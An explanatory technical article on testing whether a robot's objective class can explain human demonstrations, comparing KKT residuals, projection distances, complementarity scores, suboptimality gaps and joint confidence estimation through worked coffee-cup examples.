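# Testing whether a robot's objective class is adequate using human demonstrations

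## What is an objective class, and when is it inadequate?

Many robots learn what people want from how people behave. A person guides the robot's arm through a task (a demonstration) or pushes the arm while the robot works (a correction), and software infers the objective behind the movement. The software searches only a fixed set of objectives, called the robot's objective class, which an engineer chose in advance. The class is inadequate when the person cares about something that no objective in it expresses. The software usually returns an answer anyway, and the robot plans its next movements around a preference the person doesn't have. Researchers have developed tests that use the same human input to detect this problem by checking whether any objective in the class explains what the person did.

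The standard example is a robot carrying a cup of coffee. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had people guide a seven-jointed arm from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, down to a spot just above a table. The robot could score a movement only by the effort it takes, the cup's distance from the table, and whether the cup comes too near the laptop. Suppose the person wants to keep the cup away from their own body so that coffee doesn't spill on their clothes. The robot's software doesn't represent bodies, so it can only attribute the person's path to a preference about the laptop, the table or effort, and all of these attributions are wrong.

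### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written x, is the list of positions the arm passes through from the start of a movement to its end. A feature is a number computed from the trajectory that measures one aspect of it. The cup robot's effort feature adds up the squared speeds along the trajectory. Its table feature adds up the distance to the table at every recorded point. Its laptop feature adds up L minus the distance to the laptop at every recorded point within distance L of the laptop, and points farther away add nothing.

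Φ(x) stands for the list of these three numbers, and θ for a list of three weights, which say how much each feature counts. The cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum:

C(x) = θ · Φ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

A lower cost is better. Weights of (0, 1, 0) describe someone who cares only about how far the cup is from the table, and (0, 0, 1) describes someone who cares only about the laptop. Each choice of θ is one objective, and the objective class contains every choice the engineer permits. The class is also called the hypothesis space or objective space in the literature, and control engineers call the features from which they build it a basis of cost functions. Many papers maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost, which changes only the sign.

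Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the best trajectory. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) note in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* that an observer can therefore recover the weights only up to a scale factor. Engineers set the scale by convention. Bobu and colleagues, for instance, keep θ at length one.

The weighted sum is still a common choice, though it looks crude. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses it with features that can come from an engineer, a learning algorithm or a language model that reads a description of the task. A feature can therefore be as complicated as a neural network. Even so, Bobu and colleagues stress that any model, hand-built or learned, can fail to capture the motive behind some human action.

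### How a robot infers an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for an objective that would account for it, whereas ordinary planning starts from an objective and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Control engineers call closely related methods inverse optimal control. Learning an objective has an advantage over copying behaviour because the objective can still apply when the surroundings change. If someone moves the laptop, a robot with the right weights can plan a new path around it, while one that replays a recorded path can't adapt.

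Real people do not behave optimally, least of all when they wrestle a heavy arm with seven joints. Most IRL methods therefore use a noisily rational model, in which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In the usual version the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost:

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories x′ that the person could have chosen, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. For continuous movements, the sum becomes an integral. The confidence parameter β sets how closely behaviour follows the objective. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely, whatever its cost. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the lowest cost. If one path has a cost of 1 and another a cost of 2, a person with β = 1 takes the first about 2.7 times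 as often as the second, and a person with β = 3 takes it about 20 times as often.

The robot can use this formula with Bayes' rule to infer θ from an observed trajectory. It multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that θ gives to the trajectory, then rescales the results so that they sum to one over the class.

### Three ways a class can fall short

The most obvious defect is a missing feature, as with the person's body in the cup example. If two trajectories have the same effort, table and laptop scores, but one passes ten centimetres from the person's chest and the other sixty, their costs are equal under every θ, because θ multiplies the same three numbers both times. No choice of weights can make the robot prefer the wider path, however many more demonstrations it receives. Bobu and colleagues give another example, in which a householder guides a robot to handle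 fragile things gently, but the robot has no representation of fragility.

A feature can also be present in the wrong mathematical form. The cup robot's table feature is a sum over the whole path, so the trajectory that minimises it drops to the tabletop at once and then skims along it. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. Both movements fit the phrase "close to the table", but the formula matches only the first. Sums over time cause a similar problem for someone who cares about the closest approach. Suppose the sphere around the laptop has a radius of 30 centimetres. A path with a single point 5 centimetres from the laptop has a penalty of 25, while a path with six points at 25 centimetres has a penalty of 30. The robot therefore prefers the first path, even though a person worried about near misses would prefer the second,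 and no positive weight on this feature reverses the robot's ranking.

Whether a feature is missing or badly shaped depends partly on how the engineer lists the features, since "closest approach" could be counted as a separate feature that the class lacks. The distinction is still useful for repairs, because an engineer can fix a badly shaped feature by rewriting the formula for something the robot already scores, whereas someone has to discover a missing feature before it can be added.

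Lastly, a class may have the right features but permit too narrow a range of weights. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, study classes in which the weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. These constraints are useful because if every basis function is convex (bowl-shaped), the mixture is convex too, and any local minimum is also the global one. Requiring the weights to sum to one only fixes the scale, but banning negative weights excludes some preferences. Under that rule, a cup robot's table feature can express "keep it low" or "height doesn't matter", but not a person's wish to keep the cup high above the papers on the table. Computational limits can also narrow the weights. Bobu and colleagues replace the continuous range of θ with a finite list to make the inference feasible, so a person whose preferences fall between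 two entries has no exact match.

An obvious response to all three defects is to make the class bigger. Jin and colleagues assume that the candidate features include all the relevant ones. They concede that this assumption is restrictive, but expect that engineers can usually satisfy it by supplying a larger set. Bobu and colleagues argue that a larger class still isn't guaranteed to cover everything, and that a robot that keeps rebuilding its class from human data risks overfitting to the most recent data. Jin and colleagues are surely right that adding features helps, but their remedy only works for considerations that somebody thought of in advance, and a designer could easily forget the coffee drinker's clothes.

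### Which objective is right, and is any of them?

A robot can also be unsure about the objective even when its class is adequate. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person is busy holding the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and so passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot has a laptop feature but lacks evidence about its weight, because the demonstrations look the same whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or had no attention to spare for it. The laptop distance is then an underspecified feature, meaning that the right objective is in the class and better teaching can single it out. Merker and colleagues have the robot request demonstrations that focus on the doubtful feature, and in *Asking Smarter Questions* they have it offer the person a choice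 between two trajectories instead. Both methods assume that the robot already has a suitable set of candidate features.

A robot that tracks its own uncertainty generally does not notice that its objective class is inadequate unless it has a special test for this. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that even methods with a full probability distribution over objectives treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without ever checking whether any of them is correct.

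Suppose a robot considers two objectives, "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the table", equally likely before it sees a demonstration. There are 1,000 possible trajectories, so a person choosing among them at random would produce any particular one with probability 0.001. If the observed trajectory has probability 0.2 under the laptop objective and 0.1 under the table objective, Bayes' rule gives the laptop objective a probability of two thirds. If the figures are instead 0.002 and 0.001, the result is still two thirds, even though the laptop objective now predicts the trajectory only slightly better than chance and the table objective no better than chance. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one over the class discards the information that both objectives are poor. One way to recover it is to infer β along with θ instead of fixing β in advance.

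The literature uses "misspecification" for several different faults, and Steinhardt and Evans point out that they can enter IRL at more than one place. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the fault is a wrong assumption about how people turn their preferences into actions, which can ruin the inference even if the right objective is in the class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies an expert whose policy (rule for choosing actions) is outside the set the learner can carry out. It assumes throughout that the true reward belongs to the learner's reward class, which is false when the objective class is inadequate.

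### Adequate for whom, at what, and how nearly

Almost no class would pass a test that required a perfect match, because hands shake and sensors make errors. Bečanović and colleagues mention that joint angles, a common input in studies of human movement, can be off by several degrees at the hip when a person walks. Bobu and colleagues therefore ask whether a class can explain behaviour "with sufficient accuracy". Somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient, and the right tolerance depends on the task. For example, a path that strays two centimetres from the ideal is acceptable when moving a cup but not when moving a scalpel.

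Whether a class is adequate also depends on the person. In their study of corrections, Bobu and colleagues expected participants to have different preferences about how the arm should do its job, so they showed everyone the same target trajectory to teach. Outside the laboratory, people have no assigned target. A class with effort, table and laptop features may be adequate for someone worried about damage to an expensive laptop but inadequate for someone worried about staining a white shirt.

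The range of tasks is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Bobu and colleagues also had people express the same wish, to keep the cup away from the body, from a different starting position, where a path that avoids the person can also stay far from the laptop. A robot that sees only such paths can explain them with a large laptop weight, so its class might seem adequate for that one task. When the starting position changes, avoiding the body no longer coincides with avoiding the laptop.

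A class is adequate for a group of people and a range of tasks, at a given tolerance, if for each person a single θ in the class explains their behaviour within that tolerance on all of the tasks. If the robot could pick a new θ for each task, it might use the laptop to explain Monday's path and the table to explain Tuesday's, and the class could pass the test without representing what the person wanted.

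### Where the tests come from

The tests grew out of two lines of work. One is in robot learning, where the 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues dealt with physical corrections and the 2020 paper extended the approach to complete demonstrations. Both drew on research on predicting human movement, in which a robot judges how well its model accounts for what the people around it do. The other line is older and more mathematical. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal, and researchers studying human movement later used inverse optimal control to ask what a walking body minimises, with mechanical energy and smoothness among the usual candidates. Since nobody knows the true list, Bečanović and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a given list can represent an observed motion. Operations researchers have a parallel field, inverse optimization, which infers the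 objective or constraints behind any kind of decision. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace it to work in the early 1990s by Burton and Toint, who estimated the costs of links in a network from routes assumed to be shortest. Early models required a perfect fit between decisions and objective, while later ones allow a misfit and try to minimise it. *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit* (2015) measures the misfit with a score patterned on the R² of statistical regression.

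## Can any objective in the class make the demonstration optimal?

The strictest test of an objective class is whether it contains an objective under which the demonstration is optimal. If it does, the class can account for the demonstration. Otherwise, the engineer needs to know how badly the class fails, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this. Unlike a test based on the confidence parameter β, these measures don't require a probability model of human error.

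A small example is enough to compare most of them. A person sets a cup on a table, where positions are measured in units of 10 centimetres. The robot's class contains mixtures of two costs: half the squared distance from the cup to a coaster at (0, 0), and half the squared distance to a coaster at (4, 0). The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are nonnegative and sum to one. The person puts the cup at (2, 3). Does any mixture make that the best position?

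### Exact feasibility

At the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped cost, the slope is zero in every direction. An observed position y is therefore optimal under the weights θ exactly when

θ₁∇f₁(y) + θ₂∇f₂(y) + … = 0

Here f₁ and f₂ are the costs in the class, and ∇f is the gradient, a list of the slopes of f in each direction. Because y is known, the gradients are fixed numbers, and the engineer doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every choice of weights. Only the weights are unknown, and they enter the equations linearly. The rules that they can't be negative and must sum to one are also linear, so Bečanović and colleagues can pose the question as a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

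The gradient of half the squared distance to a coaster is the arrow from the coaster to the cup. The two gradients at (2, 3) are (2, 3) and (−2, 3). Both have 3 as their second entry, so every mixture does too. No mixture is zero, so the class fails the test.

Suppose the engineer now adds a third cost, half the squared distance to a point at (2, 6) near the person's chair. Its gradient at the cup is (0, −3), and weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give

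0.25 × (2, 3) + 0.25 × (−2, 3) + 0.5 × (0, −3) = (0, 0)

The cup's position is now optimal, but this doesn't show that the person cares about (2, 6). A cost centred at (2, 5), with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, would also have made the position optimal, and larger classes generally fit demonstrations more easily.

Real planning problems also have constraints, such as the edge of the table or the limits of the robot's joints. The best permitted position may be right against a constraint, where the cost would keep falling if the cup could go further. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions handle this case by adding a term to the gradient for each constraint. The term for a limit such as the table's edge must be zero unless the observed position touches that limit. If the costs and the permitted region are convex, and some permitted point lies strictly inside all the limits, the positions that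 satisfy the KKT conditions are exactly the optimal ones. The added terms enter the equations linearly, so the test is still a linear program.

The convexity assumption is a serious restriction for robots. The cup robot's laptop penalty, for example, is highest at the laptop, so it is shaped like a hill and isn't convex. A mixture that contains it can have zero slope at a path that is better only than nearby paths, such as one that passes the laptop on the left when passing on the right would be better. The linear program would accept such a path, so when a class includes hill-shaped penalties, passing the exact test doesn't show that any objective in the class makes the demonstration optimal. Failing it still shows that none does, provided the objectives are smooth and the demonstration isn't pressed against a constraint, because a smooth objective has zero slope at any such optimum.

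The test also rejects objective classes far too easily. Every mixture of the coaster costs has a single best position, so if a person sets the cup down twice and the two spots differ by a millimetre, no choice of weights makes both optimal. Chan and colleagues (2015) describe a similar problem with linear costs. A linear cost over a region with flat sides always has its optimum on the boundary, so no linear cost makes a decision just inside the boundary exactly optimal. They also show that when the region is bounded, the classical version of the test finds a cost for every point outside it, because that version doesn't check whether the decision obeys the constraints. A small sensor error can therefore change the result either way, depending on the direction of the error.

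### The residual of the optimality conditions

One way to relax the test is to choose the weights that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions and report the remaining error, called the KKT residual. Choosing these weights is a least-squares problem. Bečanović and colleagues credit the approach to a 2011 paper by Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, and say it takes almost no time even when the planning model is nonlinear and has many dimensions. In the two-coaster example, equal weights leave a gradient of (0, 3), so the residual is 3.

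The size of this number is hard to interpret because it is a slope, measured in cost per unit of movement. If the engineer multiplies both costs by ten, the residual becomes 30, although the preferences and the best positions stay the same.

Unequal scaling is worse because it can change which objective the method selects. Suppose the engineer multiplies only the second coaster's cost by nine. The possible best positions still form the line between the coasters, but the weights that lead to each point change. With weights 1 − t and t, the gradient at the cup is now (2 − 20t, 3 + 24t), and its length is smallest at t = 0. The method therefore puts all the weight on the first coaster, only because that coaster's cost is flatter, and predicts a cup at (0, 0), at a squared distance of 13 from the real one. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have predicted (2, 0), at a squared distance of 9, but they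 have a larger residual (5.4 against 3.6).

Bečanović and colleagues warn that what counts as a good residual "can wildly vary from problem to problem". It can even vary within one problem, depending on how much the cost's curvature differs between directions. They add that these methods are sensitive to noise and statistically inconsistent, meaning that the estimates need not approach the right answer with more data. Only a residual of zero has a clear meaning without calibration for the task.

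### The distance to the nearest optimum

A distance between movements is easier to judge than a slope. Every permitted choice of weights has a best trajectory (or several), and together these make up the set of optima that the class can generate. Bečanović and colleagues propose measuring the squared distance from the observation y to the nearest member of this set:

p* = the minimum of ‖y − x‖² over all x that are optimal for some θ in the class

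In the coaster example, the optimum for weights (θ₁, θ₂) is (4θ₂, 0), so the optima form the segment between (0, 0) and (4, 0). The nearest point to the cup is (2, 0), and p* is 9. The best objective in the class therefore misplaces the cup by 30 centimetres, which an engineer can compare with the error expected from an unsteady hand or a poor sensor. Adding the third cost turns the segment into a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 6). The cup is inside it, so p* drops to 0.

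Researchers who study human movement were already computing something very similar with the bi-level approach. An outer program adjusts the weights while an inner one plans the best movement for each choice, until the planned movement is as close as possible to the recorded one. This is slow but handles noisy data fairly well. Bečanović and colleagues use the remaining distance to judge whether the class is adequate, and their main technical contribution is a way to bound that distance.

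A bound is necessary because the search can stop in the wrong place. The optima in the coaster example lie on a straight line only because both costs curve equally in all directions. Suppose one cost, centred at (0, 0), curves nine times as sharply front to back as side to side, and another, centred at (4, 4), does the opposite. The optima of their mixtures then lie on a curve that passes through (3.6, 0.4), far from the midpoint (2, 2). For a cup at (1.7, 1.7), a downhill search that starts with all the weight on the second cost stops at a squared distance of about 5.0, although another part of the curve comes within a squared distance of about 2.8. An engineer who tolerates squared distances up to 4 would therefore wrongly reject the class.

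Such a search gives only an upper bound on p*, since it shows that the class can do at least that well. Rejecting the class requires a lower bound, which is difficult to compute because the optimality conditions multiply unknown weights by unknown positions. Bečanović and colleagues replace each of these products with a new unknown and arrange them in a matrix. In a genuine solution, every entry of the matrix is the product of two numbers from a single list, which makes the matrix "rank one". They drop this requirement and require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (roughly, the matrix counterpart of a nonnegative number). The result is a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that solvers can handle at moderate sizes.

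The relaxed problem allows every solution to the original problem, along with some others, so its minimum can't be higher than p*. Adding conditions that every original solution already meets tightens the bound. For example, if the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the product of any two can't exceed one quarter. If the solver returns a rank-one matrix, the bound is exact.

The engineer can then compare both bounds with a tolerance. If the lower bound is above the tolerance, no weights are good enough and the class needs new costs. If the upper bound is below the tolerance, the search has already found weights that are good enough. If the tolerance lies between the bounds, the comparison doesn't show whether such weights exist.

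The numerical examples in the paper are small and artificial. One has five quadratic costs in two dimensions without constraints, and the other has three quadratic costs in three dimensions with constraints. For the first, Bečanović and colleagues added random noise to a test point to make 100 observations and averaged the distance that each method found:

| Method | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from the matrix inequality | 3.78 |
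| Local search over the weights | 4.09 |
| Minimising the KKT residual | 6.98 |
| True value, from a grid search combined with local search | 4.09 |

The local search got the right answer, and the lower bound came within 8 percent of it. The residual method chose objectives whose optima were on average 71 percent farther from the observations than necessary.

Bečanović and colleagues left tests on recorded human movement to future work. They presented the paper at a conference in 2022 and posted it as a preprint in October 2025. The bounds cover convex quadratic costs with linear constraints, and they acknowledge that complex mechanical systems would need an extension of the method. A seven-jointed arm that has to avoid a laptop is such a system. The examples are good evidence against trusting the KKT residual when the class is wrong, but they provide little evidence of how well the projection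 test would work on a robot.

### A score between 0 and 1

An error of 30 centimetres is large on a tray and small in a warehouse. Chan and colleagues build this context into the score itself. They consider linear costs over a region with m flat sides, and start from the smallest shift that would make the observed decision optimal under some cost other than zero. For a decision inside the region, that means moving it to the nearest side. The cost vector that fits best is then perpendicular to that side, so with no further restrictions on the costs, finding it only takes a comparison of m ratios. Their score, the coefficient of complementarity, is

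ρ = 1 − ‖ε*‖ / (average of ‖ε¹‖, …, ‖εᵐ‖)

where ε* is the smallest shift and εⁱ is the shift needed to reach side i without leaving the region. Take a cup on a square table, 10 units by 10, halfway along the left edge and 1 unit in from it. Its distances to the four sides are 1, 9, 5 and 5, which average 5, so ρ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A cup at the exact centre would score 0 and a cup on the edge would score 1.

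The formula follows the R² of regression, which is one minus the share of the variation that the model leaves unexplained. R² compares the model with the simplest possible prediction, the average of the data, while ρ compares it with a cost vector drawn at random from the m that are perpendicular to the sides. Chan and colleagues prove that ρ, like R², lies between 0 and 1, reaches its maximum at the error-minimising fit, and never falls when the engineer frees a cost coefficient that had been fixed at zero. They warn that this last property can lead to overfitting. The score can also be negative if the engineer restricts the cost vectors but not the baseline. A negative value then means that the best permitted cost does worse than the unrestricted ones do on average.

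Values of ρ aren't comparable across problems, even though ρ has no units. If the table is 30 units long instead of 10, and the cup is still 1 unit from the left edge, the distances are 1, 29, 5 and 5. Their average is 10, and ρ rises to 0.9 because of the extra empty table at the far end. Chan and colleagues say that no single threshold works for every problem, and suggest that users also watch how ρ changes from one model to the next.

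The choice of error measure also affects which objective is inferred. Chan and colleagues define versions that measure error as a shift in the decision, or as the absolute or relative difference in cost between the observed decision and the best one. In one of their examples, the observed decision is (2.5, 3) in a four-sided region. The absolute cost version gives a cost vector of (0.4, −0.6), under which a smaller first coordinate is better, while the relative version gives one proportional to (−2, −1), under which a larger first coordinate is better. Their formulas give ρ values of about 0.58 and 0.68, respectively. Choosing the relative version for its higher score would therefore reverse the person's apparent preference about the first coordinate without any new information about the person.

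ρ was designed for a single decision and a linear cost, and Chan and colleagues demonstrate it on production planning and cancer therapy. Its lesson for robotics is mainly that a raw misfit needs a baseline.

### How much the demonstration gives up

Distance can exaggerate a difference that nobody cares about. An arm with seven joints can usually carry a cup along the same path with its elbow high or low. If the class scores only the cup's path, the two movements are equally good, but a person who holds the elbow midway might seem to be far from the planner's solution when the distance is taken over joint angles. It makes more sense here to measure how much worse the demonstration scores than the best possible movement. For a robot with costs θ · Φ(x), this suboptimality gap is

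gap(θ) = θ · Φ(demonstration) − the minimum of θ · Φ(x) over all possible x

In the coaster example, the gap is half the squared distance to the optimum, so equal weights give a gap of 4.5 and no other weights do better. When an objective curves more in some directions than in others, the gap no longer depends on distance alone. A demonstration far from the optimum along a flat valley can have almost no gap, while a closer one on a steep slope can have a large gap.

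Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, develop the theory of this gap for sequential decision-making. They write J*(r) for the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve under a reward function r, and J(r) for the expected total the demonstrator's policy achieves. The gap is J*(r) − J(r), and a smaller gap means the reward is more compatible with the demonstrations.

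Earlier theoretical work concentrated on the feasible reward set, which contains every reward with a gap of exactly zero. Lazzati and colleagues explain why this is too blunt with an example in which a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup. Two candidate rewards each give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Both rank the cake first, so neither is in the feasible set, even though the first is almost right about the muffin, with a gap of 0.01, and the second is badly wrong, with a gap of 1.

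If the engineer knows that the person is imperfect and loses between L and U, Lazzati and colleagues measure how far a reward's gap lies outside that range. A gap that is too small therefore counts against a reward, just as one that is too large does. If the range is 0.1 to 0.3, the first reward is off by 0.09 and the second by 0.7.

A single slip by the demonstrator can also shrink the feasible set sharply, which matters for testing a class. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case with many equally likely situations and two actions in each. The class has a single feature, which records whether the agent takes the first action, and its weight lies between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, every weight from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the demonstrator takes the second action in just one situation, the only feasible weight is 0, which expresses no preference between the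 actions. This happens even with a million situations, where the slip raises the gap for a weight of 1 only from zero to one millionth.

They also use this to prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently in large problems. To tell the two demonstrators apart, a learner has to check all S situations, and S is infinite when positions are continuous. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe a more general case. With linear rewards, the set shrinks to the zero reward if at every time step no flat boundary can separate the features of the demonstrator's actions from those of the alternatives.

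Estimating the gap is more practical. The algorithm in *Reward Compatibility* works with two separate numbers. It estimates J(r) by averaging the reward over the demonstrations, and it estimates J*(r) by exploring the environment and planning with what it finds. It then accepts r if the difference is below a threshold. Lazzati and colleagues prove how many trajectories guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated gap is within ε of the true one. For tasks with H steps, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers grow no faster than this:

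| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploratory trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| S states and A actions | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Rewards and dynamics linear in d known features | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H⁵d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

The second row does not depend on the number of states, so the method still works when there are infinitely many. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies every entry by four. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) also prove a lower bound for the first row, which shows that no algorithm can manage with substantially less exploration in the worst case.

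These guarantees are of limited help to someone planning a session with a robot arm. Suppose there are 100 candidate objectives and a 10-step task with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. To estimate J(r) within 0.25 for all the candidates, with a permitted chance of error of δ = 0.05, the bound in the 2025 proof, (2H²/ε²) ln(4 × 100/δ), calls for about 7,200 demonstrations. Here ε = 0.5, because the proof splits the error between J and J*. Nobody will guide an arm that many times. However, the bound covers the worst case, in which the person's behaviour varies as much as possible. If the person nearly repeats the same movement, a few demonstrations would be enough to estimate the average. The exploration figures matter less for a robot that already has a good model of its own arm, because it can compute J*(r) by planning.

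Without exploration or a good model, the gap may be impossible to determine. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with a demonstrator who has two actions available and always takes the same one. If the untried action leads somewhere rewarding, the gap under their chosen reward is 1, and if it doesn't, the gap is 0. No number of these demonstrations can show which is true. A robot that has only watched people carry cups around the left side of a table has the same problem if it can't tell whether the right side is clear. For such cases, Lazzati and colleagues estimate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. A class would fail for certain only if the smallest possible gap were too large for every objective in it.

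The gap also extends easily to several tasks. Lazzati and colleagues suggest looking for one reward whose largest gap across all environments stays below a limit, which fits the requirement that a single θ explain a person's behavior on every task.

### Fixing the scale

Lazzati and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its gap by the same number. This implies a problem for any test that searches a class for the smallest gap. Halving all the weights θ halves the gap, and at θ = 0 the gap is zero for any demonstration, so a class that includes the zero reward would always pass. The search is meaningful only under a rule that excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale of the others.

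θ can be scaled in either of the usual ways, by setting its length to one or by making non-negative weights sum to one. Chan and colleagues, whose cost coefficients can be negative, make the absolute values sum to one. The choice can change which objective fits better and whether either is accepted. Suppose the weights (1, 0) have a gap of 0.30 and the weights (1, 1) have a gap of 0.50. If θ must have length one, the second gap shrinks to about 0.35 and the first objective fits better. If the weights must sum to one, the second gap shrinks to 0.25 and the second objective fits better. With a tolerance of 0.28, an engineer would reject both objectives under the first rule but accept the second objective under the second rule.

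A fixed scale doesn't remove every empty explanation either. If a feature such as the weight of the cup has the same value on every trajectory, an objective that depends only on that feature makes every movement optimal, so the gap is zero. One remedy would be to divide the gap by the difference between the best and worst scores over a reference set of trajectories, and to exclude objectives for which that difference is zero. The result would not change if the engineer rescaled the reward or added a constant to it, but it would depend on the reference set, much as ρ depends on the size of the table.

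Lazzati and colleagues consider a simpler alternative, the ratio J(r)/J*(r), which is unaffected by scale. But it requires nonnegative rewards and changes when a constant is added to all of them. The reward that gave the muffin 0 and the cake 1 has a ratio of 0, but adding 9 to every option raises the ratio to 0.9 without changing any preference. They keep the difference as their main measure, partly because most of the reinforcement learning literature uses it and partly because it is easier to analyse.

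### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it computes | Units | What it assumes | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact feasibility | Whether any weights satisfy the optimality conditions at the demonstration | None (yes or no) | Smooth, convex costs, known constraints and no noise | Not applicable; a "no" means that no objective in the class makes the demonstration exactly optimal |
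| KKT residual | The smallest amount by which the optimality conditions fail | Cost per unit of movement | Smooth, convex costs and a demonstration close to some optimum | Either a poor fit or steep costs, which the number alone can't distinguish |
| Projection distance p* | The squared distance from the demonstration to the nearest optimum the class can generate | Squared units of the trajectory | Convex costs; for the computed lower bound, also quadratic costs and linear constraints | Every objective in the class predicts a clearly different movement |
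| Coefficient of complementarity ρ | One minus the fitting error divided by an average error | None (normally 0 to 1) | Linear costs, a region with flat sides and a single decision | A good fit compared with the baseline |
| Smallest suboptimality gap in the class | How much the demonstration loses under the objective that suits it best | Units of reward or cost | A reliable estimate of the best possible score, and a rule that fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward | The demonstration is a costly choice under every objective in the class |

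## How can the test allow for imperfect demonstrators?

With all of these measures, the engineer has to decide separately how much of a misfit to attribute to human error. Bobu and colleagues' 2020 method includes human error in the test itself. The robot estimates both which objective the person has and how closely the person follows it. Someone who follows an objective clumsily should still score better on it than someone who moves at random. If the demonstrations look close to random under every objective in the class, the class is probably inadequate.

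### Estimating θ and β together

The method starts from the noisily rational model, with the cost written out as θ · Φ(x):

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ · Φ(x′))

Engineers usually pick a value for β and leave it alone. Bobu and colleagues treat β as a second unknown. Their robot keeps a belief b(θ, β), which assigns a probability to every pair of weights and confidence, and updates it after each demonstration:

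b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ̄, β̄) b(θ̄, β̄)

Here the sum runs over every pair (θ̄, β̄), so the new probabilities add up to one.

If the class contains the person's objective, the demonstrations should be fairly close to optimal under that objective, and the belief should move towards high values of β. If it doesn't, even a careful person's movements will look haphazard under every θ, and the belief should move towards low values. Bobu and colleagues therefore call β the robot's "situational confidence" in its ability to explain what the person is doing. One robot can infer a low β for a skilled demonstrator while another robot, with the right features, infers a high β for the same person.

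To test the class, the robot uses its belief to find the most probable β for each θ. If all of these values are below a threshold ε, it raises a flag. They must all be low because even an adequate class consists mostly of objectives that are wrong for any particular person, and those objectives also get low values.

### An example with three paths

Suppose the cup robot has only two features, a laptop penalty and a height penalty, and the person can choose among three paths. Path A has penalties of (0, 1), so it avoids the laptop but stays high above the table. Path B has penalties of (1, 0), so it stays low but passes over the laptop. Path D has penalties of (1, 1), so it passes high over the laptop, but it is the only path that keeps the coffee away from the person's shirt.

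The class contains three objectives: (1, 0) for someone who cares only about the laptop, (0, 1) for someone who cares only about height, and (0.707, 0.707) for someone who cares about both equally. β is either 0 or 2, and the robot starts with all six pairs equally likely. The model predicts each path with these probabilities:

| Objective and confidence | Path A | Path B | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|
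| (1, 0), β = 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| (0, 1), β = 2 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
| (0.707, 0.707), β = 2 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.108 |
| Any of the three, β = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Suppose someone worried about their shirt demonstrates D. This path has probability 0.333 under each of the three pairs with β = 0, which sums to 1. Under the three pairs with β = 2, it has probabilities 0.1065, 0.1065 and 0.1084, which sum to about 0.321. The probability that β is 0 is therefore 1 / 1.321, or 0.76. A second demonstration of D raises it to 0.91. For each of the three objectives, β = 0 is now more probable than β = 2, so the robot raises the flag with any threshold between 0 and 2.

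The robot also learns almost nothing about θ from D. When β is 0, every objective makes the same predictions, so the demonstration is not evidence for one over another. After one demonstration of D, each of the three objectives still has a probability within 0.001 of one third.

Suppose another person cares about the laptop and demonstrates A twice. The probability of β = 2 is then 0.71, most of it on the laptop objective. Ten demonstrations of A would raise that probability above 0.999. Two demonstrations of A change the belief less than two of D did, because the total for β = 2 includes the height objective, which predicts A badly.

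This is a good reason to apply the threshold to each θ separately instead of to the overall probability of a low β. If the class had ten objectives, eight of which predicted A as badly as the height objective does, two demonstrations of A would leave the overall probability of β = 2 at only 0.45. The laptop objective would still explain the person's demonstrations very well, and β = 2 would still be the more probable value for that objective. Adding irrelevant objectives to a class can lower the overall probability of β = 2, but it can't trigger the flag.

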